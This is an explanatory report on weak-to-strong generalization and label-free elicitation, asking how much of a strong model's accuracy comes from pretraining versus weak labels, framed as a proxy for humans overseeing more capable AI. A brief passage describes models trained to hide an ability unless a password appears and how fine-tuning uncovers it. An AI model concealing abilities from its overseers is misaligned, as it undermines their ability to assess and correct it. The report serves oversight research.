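# When Methods Without Labels Match Training on Weak Labels: What This Shows About Where a Strong Model's Answers Come From

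## Weak supervisors, strong students and the meaning of "prior"

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable language model, when trained on often-wrong answers from a less capable source, to become more accurate than that source. OpenAI researchers named it in 2023 and studied it as a stand-in for a future problem in which people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. Other methods get comparable accuracy from a strong model without supplying any answers, which is evidence about where the strong model's accuracy comes from.

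### Base models, prompts and labels

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or suit anyone's preferences. Given a question, a base model continues the text. It may write an answer or a list of similar questions, since both are common in the text it learned from.

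There are two main ways to get such a model to do a particular task, e.g., judging whether a product review is favorable. The first is prompting, which changes only the text the model is given. A zero-shot prompt describes the task and gives the input, and a few-shot prompt adds some examples with their answers. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces the usual illustration from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. The zero-shot prompt is an instruction to translate English to French followed by the word "cheese", and the few-shot prompt inserts pairs such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer" before "cheese". GPT-3 was typically given a few dozen examples, and on many tasks it came close to the best fine-tuned models of the time.

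Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the task. Each batch adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the desired answers more probable.

An example's label is the answer attached to it. A gold label is one that the experimenters treat as correct and use for scoring, though sometimes it only records a person's judgment. When the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, for example, the gold label is just the choice some human labeler made. A weak label comes from a weak supervisor, which may be a smaller model or a person who is often wrong on the task. The errors in weak labels tend to be concentrated on examples that are hard for the supervisor, which makes them more difficult to correct for than random errors.

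### The experiment

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise systems far more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the future system. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data. The largest used about ten million times as much compute in pretraining as the smallest.

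Their main tests were 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. They turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions with the two answers about equally common, so that guessing scores 50%. (A multiple-choice question became several question-and-answer pairs, each to be marked right or wrong.) The procedure then ran as follows:

1. Split the training data in half, keeping related questions together, and fine-tune a small model on the gold labels of the first half. This is the weak supervisor.
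2. Have the supervisor label the second half. These weak labels are "soft", i.e., they record the probability the supervisor gives to each answer, so a label might read 70% yes and 30% no.
3. Fine-tune a large base model on the second half with the weak labels. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune the same large base model on gold labels instead. This is the ceiling, an estimate of what the strong model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its training labels.

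The experimenters score all three models against gold labels on a separate test set. The student never trains on gold labels. It receives information from the first half's gold labels only through the supervisor's predictions, including the wrong ones.

To put the three scores on one scale, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It is the fraction of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

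PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student closes 15 of them, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

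Suppose a method with no labels gets 74% out of the same strong model. By the same formula, its PGR is 14/20, or 0.70, so the two methods look nearly equal on this scale, which is the kind of result at issue here. But a method without labels doesn't use the supervisor, so the supervisor's accuracy changes the method's PGR without changing its answers. If the supervisor scored 70% instead of 60%, the same method, still right 74% of the time, would have a PGR of only 0.40. PGR also exaggerates small differences when the supervisor is close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a single point of accuracy is half the scale. A claim that two methods match therefore means little without their raw accuracies and those of the supervisor and ceiling.

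### What plain fine-tuning recovered

In virtually all of the settings that Burns and colleagues tried, the student outperformed its supervisor, though by how much depended heavily on the task. This was not obvious in advance, because the student was trained to reproduce the supervisor's answers, and with unlimited data a student that imitated them perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

On the language datasets, plain fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the student had used many orders of magnitude more compute than the supervisor. The share rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

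Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. The model saw the moves of a game leading up to a puzzle and had to produce the best next move, so it could not get half the answers right by guessing. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, the reverse of the pattern on the language tasks.

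The worst results came from reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Companies use these predictions to train their assistants, and Burns and colleagues had the data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were close in size. Burns and colleagues didn't explain why this task went so much worse than the language datasets. They warned that the language results might overstate how well the method works, because the pretraining text probably contained many similar questions with their answers. Such exposure can't be the full explanation, since the pretraining data also included chess games, though the moves players made in them weren't always the best ones.

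These are results from 2023 on models long since superseded, but preference data has stayed hard for the standard methods. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base on a set of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The agents could submit predictions and see the resulting PGR as often as they liked, so gold labels guided the choice of method, though not the training of any student. One of the agents' top methods, when applied to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, improved accuracy by half a point, which is within the noise. The paper shows that nearly the whole gap can be closed for at least one pair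 of models, but it doesn't show a method that does so reliably at production scale.

### What the student brings

The student's lead over its supervisor could come partly from averaging. A learner that fits a simple rule to labels with scattered mistakes may recover the rule without the mistakes. But many rules fit any finite set of labels, so a learner that finds the right one must have been biased toward it before training on the labels.

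The word "prior" here means everything the strong model brings to a task before it sees any labels, including its pretrained knowledge and its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others. For example, if a supervisor misreads sarcastic reviews, a student trained on its labels could learn to tell whether a review is favorable, or whether this supervisor would call it favorable. The second rule fits the labels better. If the student still learns the first rule because pretraining made it easier to learn, it will be more accurate than its supervisor.

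The term "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a distribution of belief before seeing the evidence. Some theoretical work applies this meaning almost literally. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as the prior, and counts a set of answers as simpler when the model assigns them a higher joint probability. This report uses the term more loosely and doesn't depend on that formalism.

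Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much pretraining matters, as opposed to the strong model's size. They used hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through pretraining, from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students surpassed their supervisors only when taken from later checkpoints, and the transition was fairly abrupt. A given model has the same number of parameters at every checkpoint, so size alone can't explain the change.

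Yao and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of why this happens. The task depends on one target direction in a space with very many dimensions, and pretraining places the student's starting direction near it. Write r for the student's distance from the target. Close to the target, the pull toward it that comes from training on weak labels is at least

μr² − φr

where μ measures how steeply the true error rises away from the target and φ bounds the bias that the supervisor's mistakes introduce. This quantity is positive whenever r is greater than φ/μ. Flawed labels therefore still draw the student toward the truth, up to a point, and the supervisor's bias sets where the guarantee gives out. A student that starts in a random direction is in a far worse position. With training data in proportion to the number of dimensions, it learns next to nothing, even from gold labels.

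That last result follows partly from the theory's assumption that the task is of a kind that is hard to learn from scratch, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge other theoretical work in which students surpass their supervisors without any pretraining. For language models, the checkpoint experiments are better evidence, and they make a strong case that the student needs its prior. But they don't show that the labels are dispensable, since in the mathematical model it is training on the weak labels that moves the student toward the target.

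### Elicitation and teaching

Eliciting an ability means bringing out one that the model already has, while teaching means giving it one that it lacks. Burns and colleagues based their hopes on this distinction. They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether code does what the user asked for, so the supervisor would only need to elicit that ability.

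It is hard to define what a model "already has". Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a test based on which behaviors are reachable, meaning that the model can produce them within a limited budget of attempts and search. The limit is needed because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text. Training counts as elicitation if it makes reachable behaviors more frequent, and as what they call capability creation, which corresponds to teaching, if it brings new behaviors within reach. An answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts counts as reachable, so training that makes it the usual answer is elicitation, however much it raises the score on a benchmark that allows one attempt.

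This works well for long answers such as proofs or programs. It helps less with yes-or-no questions, where the model can always produce either answer and the ability in question is matching the right answer to each input. For those, it is better to think of the model as having several candidate rules available. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Depending on the task, the right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One worked example may show the model which response is wanted without teaching it any arithmetic.

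Donoway and colleagues point out that a low zero-shot score can't distinguish the two cases, because a latent ability and an absent one may look the same from outside. The amount of training required is better evidence. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that, in several model families, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. So few parameters seem too few to hold a new skill, but they could well be enough to select an existing one. In experiments on models that included Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, Donoway and colleagues also found that teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication, cut the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Training on the same task can therefore be teaching for one model and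 elicitation for another, so the distinction always depends on the model. A single round of fine-tuning can also do some of both.

If weak labels mostly elicit abilities the strong model already has, they serve to indicate which of those abilities the task requires, and there may be other ways to do that. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* lists several methods that use only a pretrained model and unlabeled questions, and that have matched fine-tuning on gold labels, a higher standard than weak ones. In the worked example above, the student trained on weak labels reached 75% and the method without labels reached 74%. These results raise the question of what the weak labels contributed.

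## The inference from equal accuracy, premise by premise

One answer is that the weak labels contributed almost nothing. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A method without labels received no answers for the task, right or wrong.
2. It was as accurate as a student trained on weak labels, with the same base model and the same test.
3. So the information needed for that accuracy was already in the base model.
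4. So the weak labels supplied little of it.

Step 2 requires both methods to start from the same base model, because otherwise a better model may make up for a worse method. It also requires a test large enough to reveal a difference. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a real gap of two or three points can easily go unnoticed.

### Three conclusions

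Suppose the match is real. Someone could draw any of these conclusions from it:

- The prior is sufficient, i.e., the base model can reach this accuracy with only unlabeled questions and a description of the task.
- The weak labels were redundant, i.e., adding them to what the label-free method already had would not make it more accurate.
- The prior did the work inside the student trained on weak labels, i.e., that student's accuracy came from pretraining and not from the labels.

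Equal accuracy is good evidence that the prior is sufficient, as long as nothing else supplied the answers. It is weaker evidence that the labels were redundant, because two methods that each get 800 of 1,000 questions right may get different ones right, so that each has correct answers the other lacks. The direct test is to give the label-free method the weak labels and see whether it improves.

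A label-free method shows what the model can do without labels, but it doesn't show what led the trained student to the right rule. Similarly, someone who could have finished a crossword unaided may still have looked up the answers. Pretraining and weak labels might each be enough to lead a model to the right rule, and the student's training run had both. Step 4 is ambiguous about which of the two was at work.

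Two students with the same score today may give different answers if a new supervisor makes different mistakes. The student that relies on its prior should answer much as before, while the one that relies on the labels will pick up the new mistakes.

### What can enter besides labels

Step 1 is rarely strictly true. An experimenter can leave out every label and still give the method a lot of information about the answers.

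The most obvious route is the wording of the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) had a model compare two chatbot replies by completing a claim that one was "more helpful and harmless" than the other, so the prompt itself contained the criteria. Even trivial formatting can affect accuracy. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompts in that experiment ended with a stray space. Llama models normally produce a word together with the space before it, so after a trailing space they tend to predict a number. Removing the space raised accuracy a little when the prompt had no examples, and by more when it had randomly labeled ones. Neither wording nor formatting reveals an answer unless the experimenter tries several wordings and keeps the one that scores best against gold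 labels.

The answer options also help. A model that only has to judge a solution it is given as "True" or "False" doesn't need to produce one.

Knowing the class balance, meaning how common each answer is, can raise accuracy substantially. Suppose half of 100 statements are true, and a model ranks every true statement as more plausible than every false one but calls the top 80 true. It is right about 70 of them. If it is told that half are true, it can move the cutoff to the middle of the ranking and be right about all 100. Burns and colleagues balanced their language datasets by randomly dropping examples from any class that made up more than 55%, which requires the gold labels. One of their training methods also set its cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counted as positive. Setting the cutoff this way usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

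Some methods use consistency relations, which are rules about which labels can go together. The rule that reply A can't be better than B while B is better than A is harmless, because it follows from the meaning of "better". But a rule built from the gold labels leaks information about them. Shrivastava and colleagues describe such a leak in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several candidate answers. The rule there requires two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their gold labels are the same. If the rule links four wrong answers and the model recognizes one of them as absurd, it labels the other three correctly without having to judge them.

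Methods that read a model's internal activations have a further problem. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe, a small classifier on those activations, to give confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The training separates the statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) labeled the groups whichever way scored better against the gold labels, as earlier work had done. This is only one yes-or-no choice, but without it a probe with 75% accuracy could just as well have 25%.

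They also used labeled data to choose which of the model's layers to read, taking the one where CCS did best on a set of math problems. Burns and colleagues likewise checked their methods against gold labels many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Wen and colleagues were stricter about their own method's main setting, which they adjusted according to how fast the search ran, without looking at accuracy.

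Extra input may have supplied part of what is credited to the base model in step 3, even if both methods get it. The comparison between the methods is fair if both get the same extra input, but unfair if only the label-free method does.

### Comparing the mistakes

Two methods with equal accuracy can still be compared by which questions they get wrong. Suppose two students each miss 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, each would miss about a fifth of the questions the other missed, so they would share about 40 errors. If they share 150, something is leading both to the same wrong answers.

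The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed to compare image classifiers with people:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the two are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. For two students at 80%, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. With 40 shared errors, c_obs is also 0.68, so κ is 0. With 150 shared errors, the two are both right on 750 questions, so c_obs is 0.90 and κ is about 0.69.

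A high κ doesn't necessarily mean that the students got their answers from the same place. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that κ partly reflects which items are difficult. Say 300 of the 1,000 questions are hard, and each student misses 180 of those and 20 of the rest. Even if chance alone decides which hard questions each one misses, they will share about 109 errors, so a baseline of 40 is too low for most real tests. Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can go, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains. A supervisor at 60% and a student at 75% can't have a κ above about 0.67, even if the supervisor misses every question the student misses.

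The errors the student shares with its supervisor can show whether the labels influenced it. The label-free method is a natural control because it uses the same base model and is tested on the same hard questions, but doesn't use the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 400 questions, and the label-free method repeats 110 of those errors just because the questions are hard. If the student trained on weak labels makes as many errors in total as the label-free method but repeats 150 of the supervisor's, it has learned something from the labels. This doesn't show that the labels made it more accurate. Burns and colleagues' students often agreed with their supervisors so much that they must have copied some mistakes.

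In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two sources of trained students' answers. They used 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. They sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right, and by whether the same strong model was right after fine-tuning on gold labels. The students trained on weak labels correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the gold-tuned model got right, and 42.2% of those that only the supervisor got right.

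Goel and colleagues go too far in attributing the 71.9% entirely to elicitation and the 42.2% entirely to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. A student can generalize from the supervisor's correct labels on other questions and so be right where the supervisor was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong gold-tuned model for any reason, including luck in training, will be right. A second gold-tuned run would show how much of the 42.2% arises that way. Still, a student that simply copied its supervisor would have scored 0% and 100% on these two groups of questions, and one that reproduced the gold-tuned model would have scored 100% and 0%. The actual students' scores fell between these extremes, which suggests that both elicitation and the supervisor's knowledge contributed.

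### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing errors after the fact does not rule out every other explanation. Experiments that change only the labels or only the model can rule out more of them.

An experimenter can test whether the particular labels matter by keeping the base model and the questions and substituting labels that are equally accurate but wrong on different questions. The labels mattered if the student's errors follow the new ones, and mattered little if its answers barely change. Burns and colleagues ran this test on SciQ, a set of science questions. They took internal features from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family and trained supervisors on only some of them. The students were linear classifiers with access to all the features, so they could reproduce a supervisor's mistakes exactly, and they were hardly more accurate than the supervisors. When the experimenters substituted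 equally accurate labels with random errors, the students did much better than their labels. Burns and colleagues also tried several other patterns of error on their language tasks at a constant error rate, and the share of the gap that students recovered varied widely. In these experiments, at least, the student's accuracy depended on more than its prior.

The reverse experiment keeps the labels the same and changes the student. Burns and colleagues' larger students did better on the language tasks under the same supervisor, and because the labels were identical, the difference must have come from the students. But size and pretraining compute rose together in these models, so Yao and colleagues' checkpoint experiments come closer to isolating the prior.

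Either experiment alone can show that one ingredient matters, but it can't rule out the other. The best design combines them by training several models on each of several sets of labels. If switching labels changes a weaker model's answers a lot but a stronger model's hardly at all, the stronger model's answers come mostly from its prior.

Even then, there may be no fixed share of the accuracy to assign to the prior and to the weak labels, because a correct result can depend on combining them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical setting in which both are needed. A model's answers there are a mixture of hidden concepts, which could be different ways of reading a request. The base model has the right answers under each concept but mixes the concepts in the wrong proportions for the task. The weak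 labels reflect the right proportions, but the answers under each concept are biased. More data from only one source never leads to the correct result, while an idealized procedure that uses both can reach it.

### Two supervisors with the same prompt

Labels can also specify which task a model should do. For example, two forum moderators might have the same 1,000 comments and the same prompt, "Should this comment be removed?" They disagree about 300 of the comments because one wants to remove insults and the other anything off topic.

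A label-free method gets identical inputs from both moderators, so it has to return the same classification to both. Random variation between runs doesn't help, since nothing links it to the right moderator. On each of the 300 disputed comments, the method's answer is wrong for one moderator. Their errors therefore add up to at least 300, and at least one moderator gets 150 or more. A better base model can't reduce these minimums, because the missing information is about what each moderator wants. Weak labels, possibly only a small number of them, can supply that information even if they are often wrong, since the two moderators' labels would differ systematically.

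Wen and colleagues tested something close to this. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted the sun poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. As they had expected, their label-free method did no better than guessing with Llama 3.1 70B.

The moderators could write more specific prompts, but this helps only if the model's answers follow the wording. Canavan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on LIAR, a collection of political statements. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and an uncorrelated label for political stance, and they changed the prompt to ask for one or the other. When they asked for factual correctness, nearly every method that used no task labels still gave answers closer to the political stance labels.

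This problem may never show up on a standard benchmark, because the classification the experimenters want is often the one the model would pick anyway. A match on such a benchmark is evidence that the model could do the task once something had indicated which task it was, but it doesn't show that labels are unnecessary when the prompt leaves the task unclear.

### Why matching gold labels means more

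A student trained on weak labels is fairly easy to match, though how easy depends on the supervisor. If the student and a label-free method fall short of the ceiling by about the same amount, they may do so for unrelated reasons. For example, the student may copy some of its supervisor's errors while the label-free method gets part of the task wrong. In Somerstep and colleagues' setting, ordinary training on weak labels also misses the target, so the two could reach similar scores even though each lacks something essential.

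A student trained on gold labels isn't held back by supervisor errors. If a label-free method still matches it, then even correct labels added little to what the model could do without them, and weak labels would normally add less. A match with gold-label training is therefore much better evidence that weak labels are redundant than a match with weak-label training, but it still doesn't show where a student trained on weak labels got its answers.

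Wen and colleagues' method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), provides two examples of such matches. It searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule. Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on these labels judged solutions to grade-school math problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% when fine-tuned on gold labels. On TruthfulQA, with Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The math result is better evidence, given the possible leak in TruthfulQA's consistency rule.

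Both comparisons used 2,560 training examples, and training on more gold labels can raise the accuracy that label-free methods have to match. Shrivastava and colleagues had more than ten times as many examples for the math problems and for a set of chatbot comparisons. Fine-tuning on all of them raised accuracy by about 10 points, while the simpler label-free methods they tested gained less, and in most cases nothing. They didn't test ICM at that size. Wen and colleagues found an advantage for good labels with only 5,000 examples. They used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to train models that predict which chatbot reply is better, and the one trained on production-quality human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

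## How much information weak labels can carry

The error rate of weak labels limits how much a student can learn from them. Anyone can calculate this limit without training a model. When the limit is very low, the labels cannot be the main source of the student's accuracy.

### The ceiling per label

One bit is the amount of information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A gold label on such a question carries one bit. Suppose a weak label is right with probability p, whether the true answer is yes or no, and that errors on different questions are independent. Then the label carries at most

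1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) measures the uncertainty about whether the label is right. For example, someone who had 1,000 labels with 75% accuracy and a list of the wrong ones could work out all 1,000 correct answers, which amount to 1,000 bits. The list takes 1,000 × H(0.75), or about 811 bits. The labels therefore supply the other 189 bits, or 0.189 bits each. At 60% accuracy a label carries 0.029 bits, and at 50% it carries none.

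In an experiment on guessing the gender of blog authors, Wen and colleagues prompted a model with 48 examples whose human labels were 53.8% accurate. Together, those labels carry about 0.2 bits. Even at 60%, the annotators' accuracy on the test questions, they would carry only 1.4 bits. The model reached 80% with gold labels or with ICM's. Someone with no knowledge of the subject would need about 28 bits to get 80% on just 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, far more than the human labels carry. With the human labels, the model scored below 80%.

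Most experiments use far more labels. At 60% accuracy, 2,560 labels can carry at most 74 bits, and at 75% accuracy, 10,000 labels can carry almost 1,900. For training sets of this size, the limit alone doesn't show that the labels contributed little.

The one-bit limit also applies to information about which rule produced the labels. Donoway and colleagues write that a single yes-or-no label can provide many bits about the rule by eliminating many candidates at once. An unlikely label can do this, but the average is at most one bit. Suppose eight rules are equally plausible and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" would identify the rule, providing 3 bits, but its probability is only one in eight. The more likely "no" eliminates one rule and provides 0.19 bits. The average is therefore 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues' formal result has a similar limit.

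Soft labels can carry more information than their average accuracy suggests. A supervisor might be certain and correct on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and report 50% on the rest. If it guesses on the rest, its hard labels are 75% accurate and carry 0.189 bits each, but its soft labels carry 0.5 bits each because they show which answers to trust. Burns and colleagues trained their students on soft labels, so a ceiling based only on their supervisors' accuracy would be too low.

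### Choosing between a rule and its opposite

Suppose pretraining has given the student a good way to sort the questions into two groups, but the student can't tell which group should get "yes". (A CCS probe is in this position until someone chooses its sign.) The student lacks only one bit of information, but that bit could determine whether it scores 80% or 20%. Much of the accuracy can therefore depend on a small share of the information.

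Weak labels can supply this bit by majority vote. The student counts how many labels agree with its rule and how many agree with the opposite, and adopts whichever has more. If the rule or its opposite is exactly right, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of choosing wrongly after n labels to

exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

About 230 labels are enough to bring the chance of a wrong choice below 1% if the labels are 60% accurate, and 37 are enough if they are 75% accurate. These figures come from a cautious bound, and an exact calculation gives about 130 and 20. But 48 labels from a supervisor with 53.8% accuracy would lead to the correct choice only about 70% of the time.

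The student's rule will usually be imperfect too. If it is right on 80% of questions and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, labels that are 60% accurate agree with it 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). The bound then requires about 640 labels.

The number of labels needed grows surprisingly slowly with the number of candidate rules. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, one is exactly right, and each of the others disagrees with it on half of the labeled questions. A wrong rule can fit the labels at least as well as the right one only if the labels are wrong on at least half of the questions where the two rules differ. Adding up the chances of this for all 999 wrong rules shows that about 1,150 labels are enough at 60% accuracy, and about 185 at 75%. Once the student has identified the right rule from the labels, it answers as accurately as the rule does, however often the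 labels were wrong.

In the 1990s Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover proved a related result about ordinary statistical classifiers. They assumed that unlimited unlabeled data show how examples are distributed in each of two classes, but not which label belongs to which class. Let R be the error rate of the best possible classifier. Without labels the learner has to guess which class is which, so its expected error is 50%. One labeled example reduces this to 2R(1 − R), which is 18% if R is 10%. With more labeled examples the error approaches R exponentially fast.

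This result assumes that the unlabeled data already separate the right classes. Reviews, for example, might cluster more clearly by product than by whether they are favorable. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) concluded that without very strong assumptions about how labels relate to inputs, unlabeled examples can't improve the guarantees on how many labels are needed. A language model is better equipped than a clustering algorithm to find the right classes, because its pretraining text includes people's judgments about reviews as well as the reviews themselves. But the distinction it draws most readily may still not be the one the experimenter wants.

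### Counting the bits a model absorbs

The ceiling limits how much information labels can supply. To measure how much a student actually learned from them, Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL), which builds on an older technique called prequential coding.

They explain the technique with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the labels.

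1. Alice compresses the first label using the model's prediction and sends it to Bob. If the model gave that label probability q, it costs −log₂ q bits, which is 0.15 bits for q = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for q = 0.1.
2. Both train their copies on the label, so the copies stay identical.
3. They repeat this for every label. Bob ends up with Alice's trained model, although she sent only labels.

The total code length is short if the model predicts the labels well from the start or learns to do so quickly. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used prequential coding to compress the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed size.

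Some of the cost reflects noise that no amount of training would make predictable. EDL subtracts an estimate of it:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss per label on new questions from the same source. On a graph of the loss per label during the first pass through the data, EDL is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at L_test. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets this kind of area as the final model's description length, so that a simple model is one that can be learned from few examples.

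If the labels are random, each one takes about one bit to encode both before and after training, so the EDL is about zero. If the student only has to choose between a rule and its opposite, the first gold label takes one bit and the rest take none, so the EDL is one bit however many labels follow. With 230 labels at 60% accuracy, an ideal learner needs about 224 bits in total, of which 223 are noise. The EDL is again about one bit, below the 6.7-bit ceiling for 230 such labels, because the student was missing only one bit of information about the rule.

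For teaching, by contrast, Donoway and colleagues describe a task made up of separate concepts, each of which the model has to encounter at least once. Suppose there are 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts, and training and test questions both draw from them at random. The table compares this task with the choice between a rule and its opposite, using gold labels for both.

| Labels | Rule or opposite: total EDL (bits) | Rule or opposite: EDL per label | 100 facts: total EDL (bits) | 100 facts: EDL per label |
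|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 180 | 1 | 0.006 | 54 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.10 |

EDL per label falls from the start when the model only needs to select a rule. When the model has to learn the facts, EDL per label rises at first, because a model that knows only a few of them still does badly on most test questions. It then falls once most labels are repeats.

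### What the experiments found

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested these predictions on real models with arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues' preview of the results lists Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B.

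When a model already had the ability, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew. When it had to learn the ability, EDL per token rose at first. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of the model's maximum performance. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, EDL was close to zero. When they taught a model a relevant skill beforehand, its EDL per token fell steadily instead of rising first. This is the best evidence that the two patterns reflect what the model already knew, because only its prior knowledge had changed.

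EDL also depends on the training procedure. For example, a learning rate that is too low can change EDL even when the model's prior knowledge is the same. Learning the expected answer format can also distort the pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

L_test uses labels from the same source as the training labels, so if a student learns to predict its weak supervisor's mistakes, its EDL goes up even as its real accuracy goes down. An experimenter would also need gold labels to tell how much of the absorbed information was about the task.

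An example in these experiments may also contain much more than a yes-or-no label. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a 2024 talk, describes models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The talk reports that fine-tuning on eight examples restored most of the hidden performance on MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, required more examples because each one provides only about one token of information.

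How much a bit helps also depends on which question it answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its response to a problem by generating yes-or-no questions for a stronger model to answer. Ten answers closed between 23% and 72% of the gap between the two models on eight benchmarks. The questions could target whatever the small model was uncertain about, and each response got ten new bits. A student trained on weak labels can't choose its questions this way, so the same number of bits may help it less.

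### How small a change to the model is enough

Another way to limit the information a model absorbs is to train very few of its parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve across model families, sizes and types of task.

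*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on random tokens could memorize 3.95 bits per parameter when all its parameters were trainable. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold roughly 400 bits, though the rate might be different when only a few parameters can change. About 2,100 weak labels with 75% accuracy could carry 400 bits, so the small size of the change doesn't show that weak labels were too poor to bring out the ability.

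Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favors the attempts with the right final answer. Changing 13 parameters, or 208 bits in total, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. They hypothesize that a worked solution contains many irrelevant details that the model also has to absorb, while a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, nearly all of it relevant. The rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits over the whole run, but the 13 parameters could store only a tiny fraction of that.

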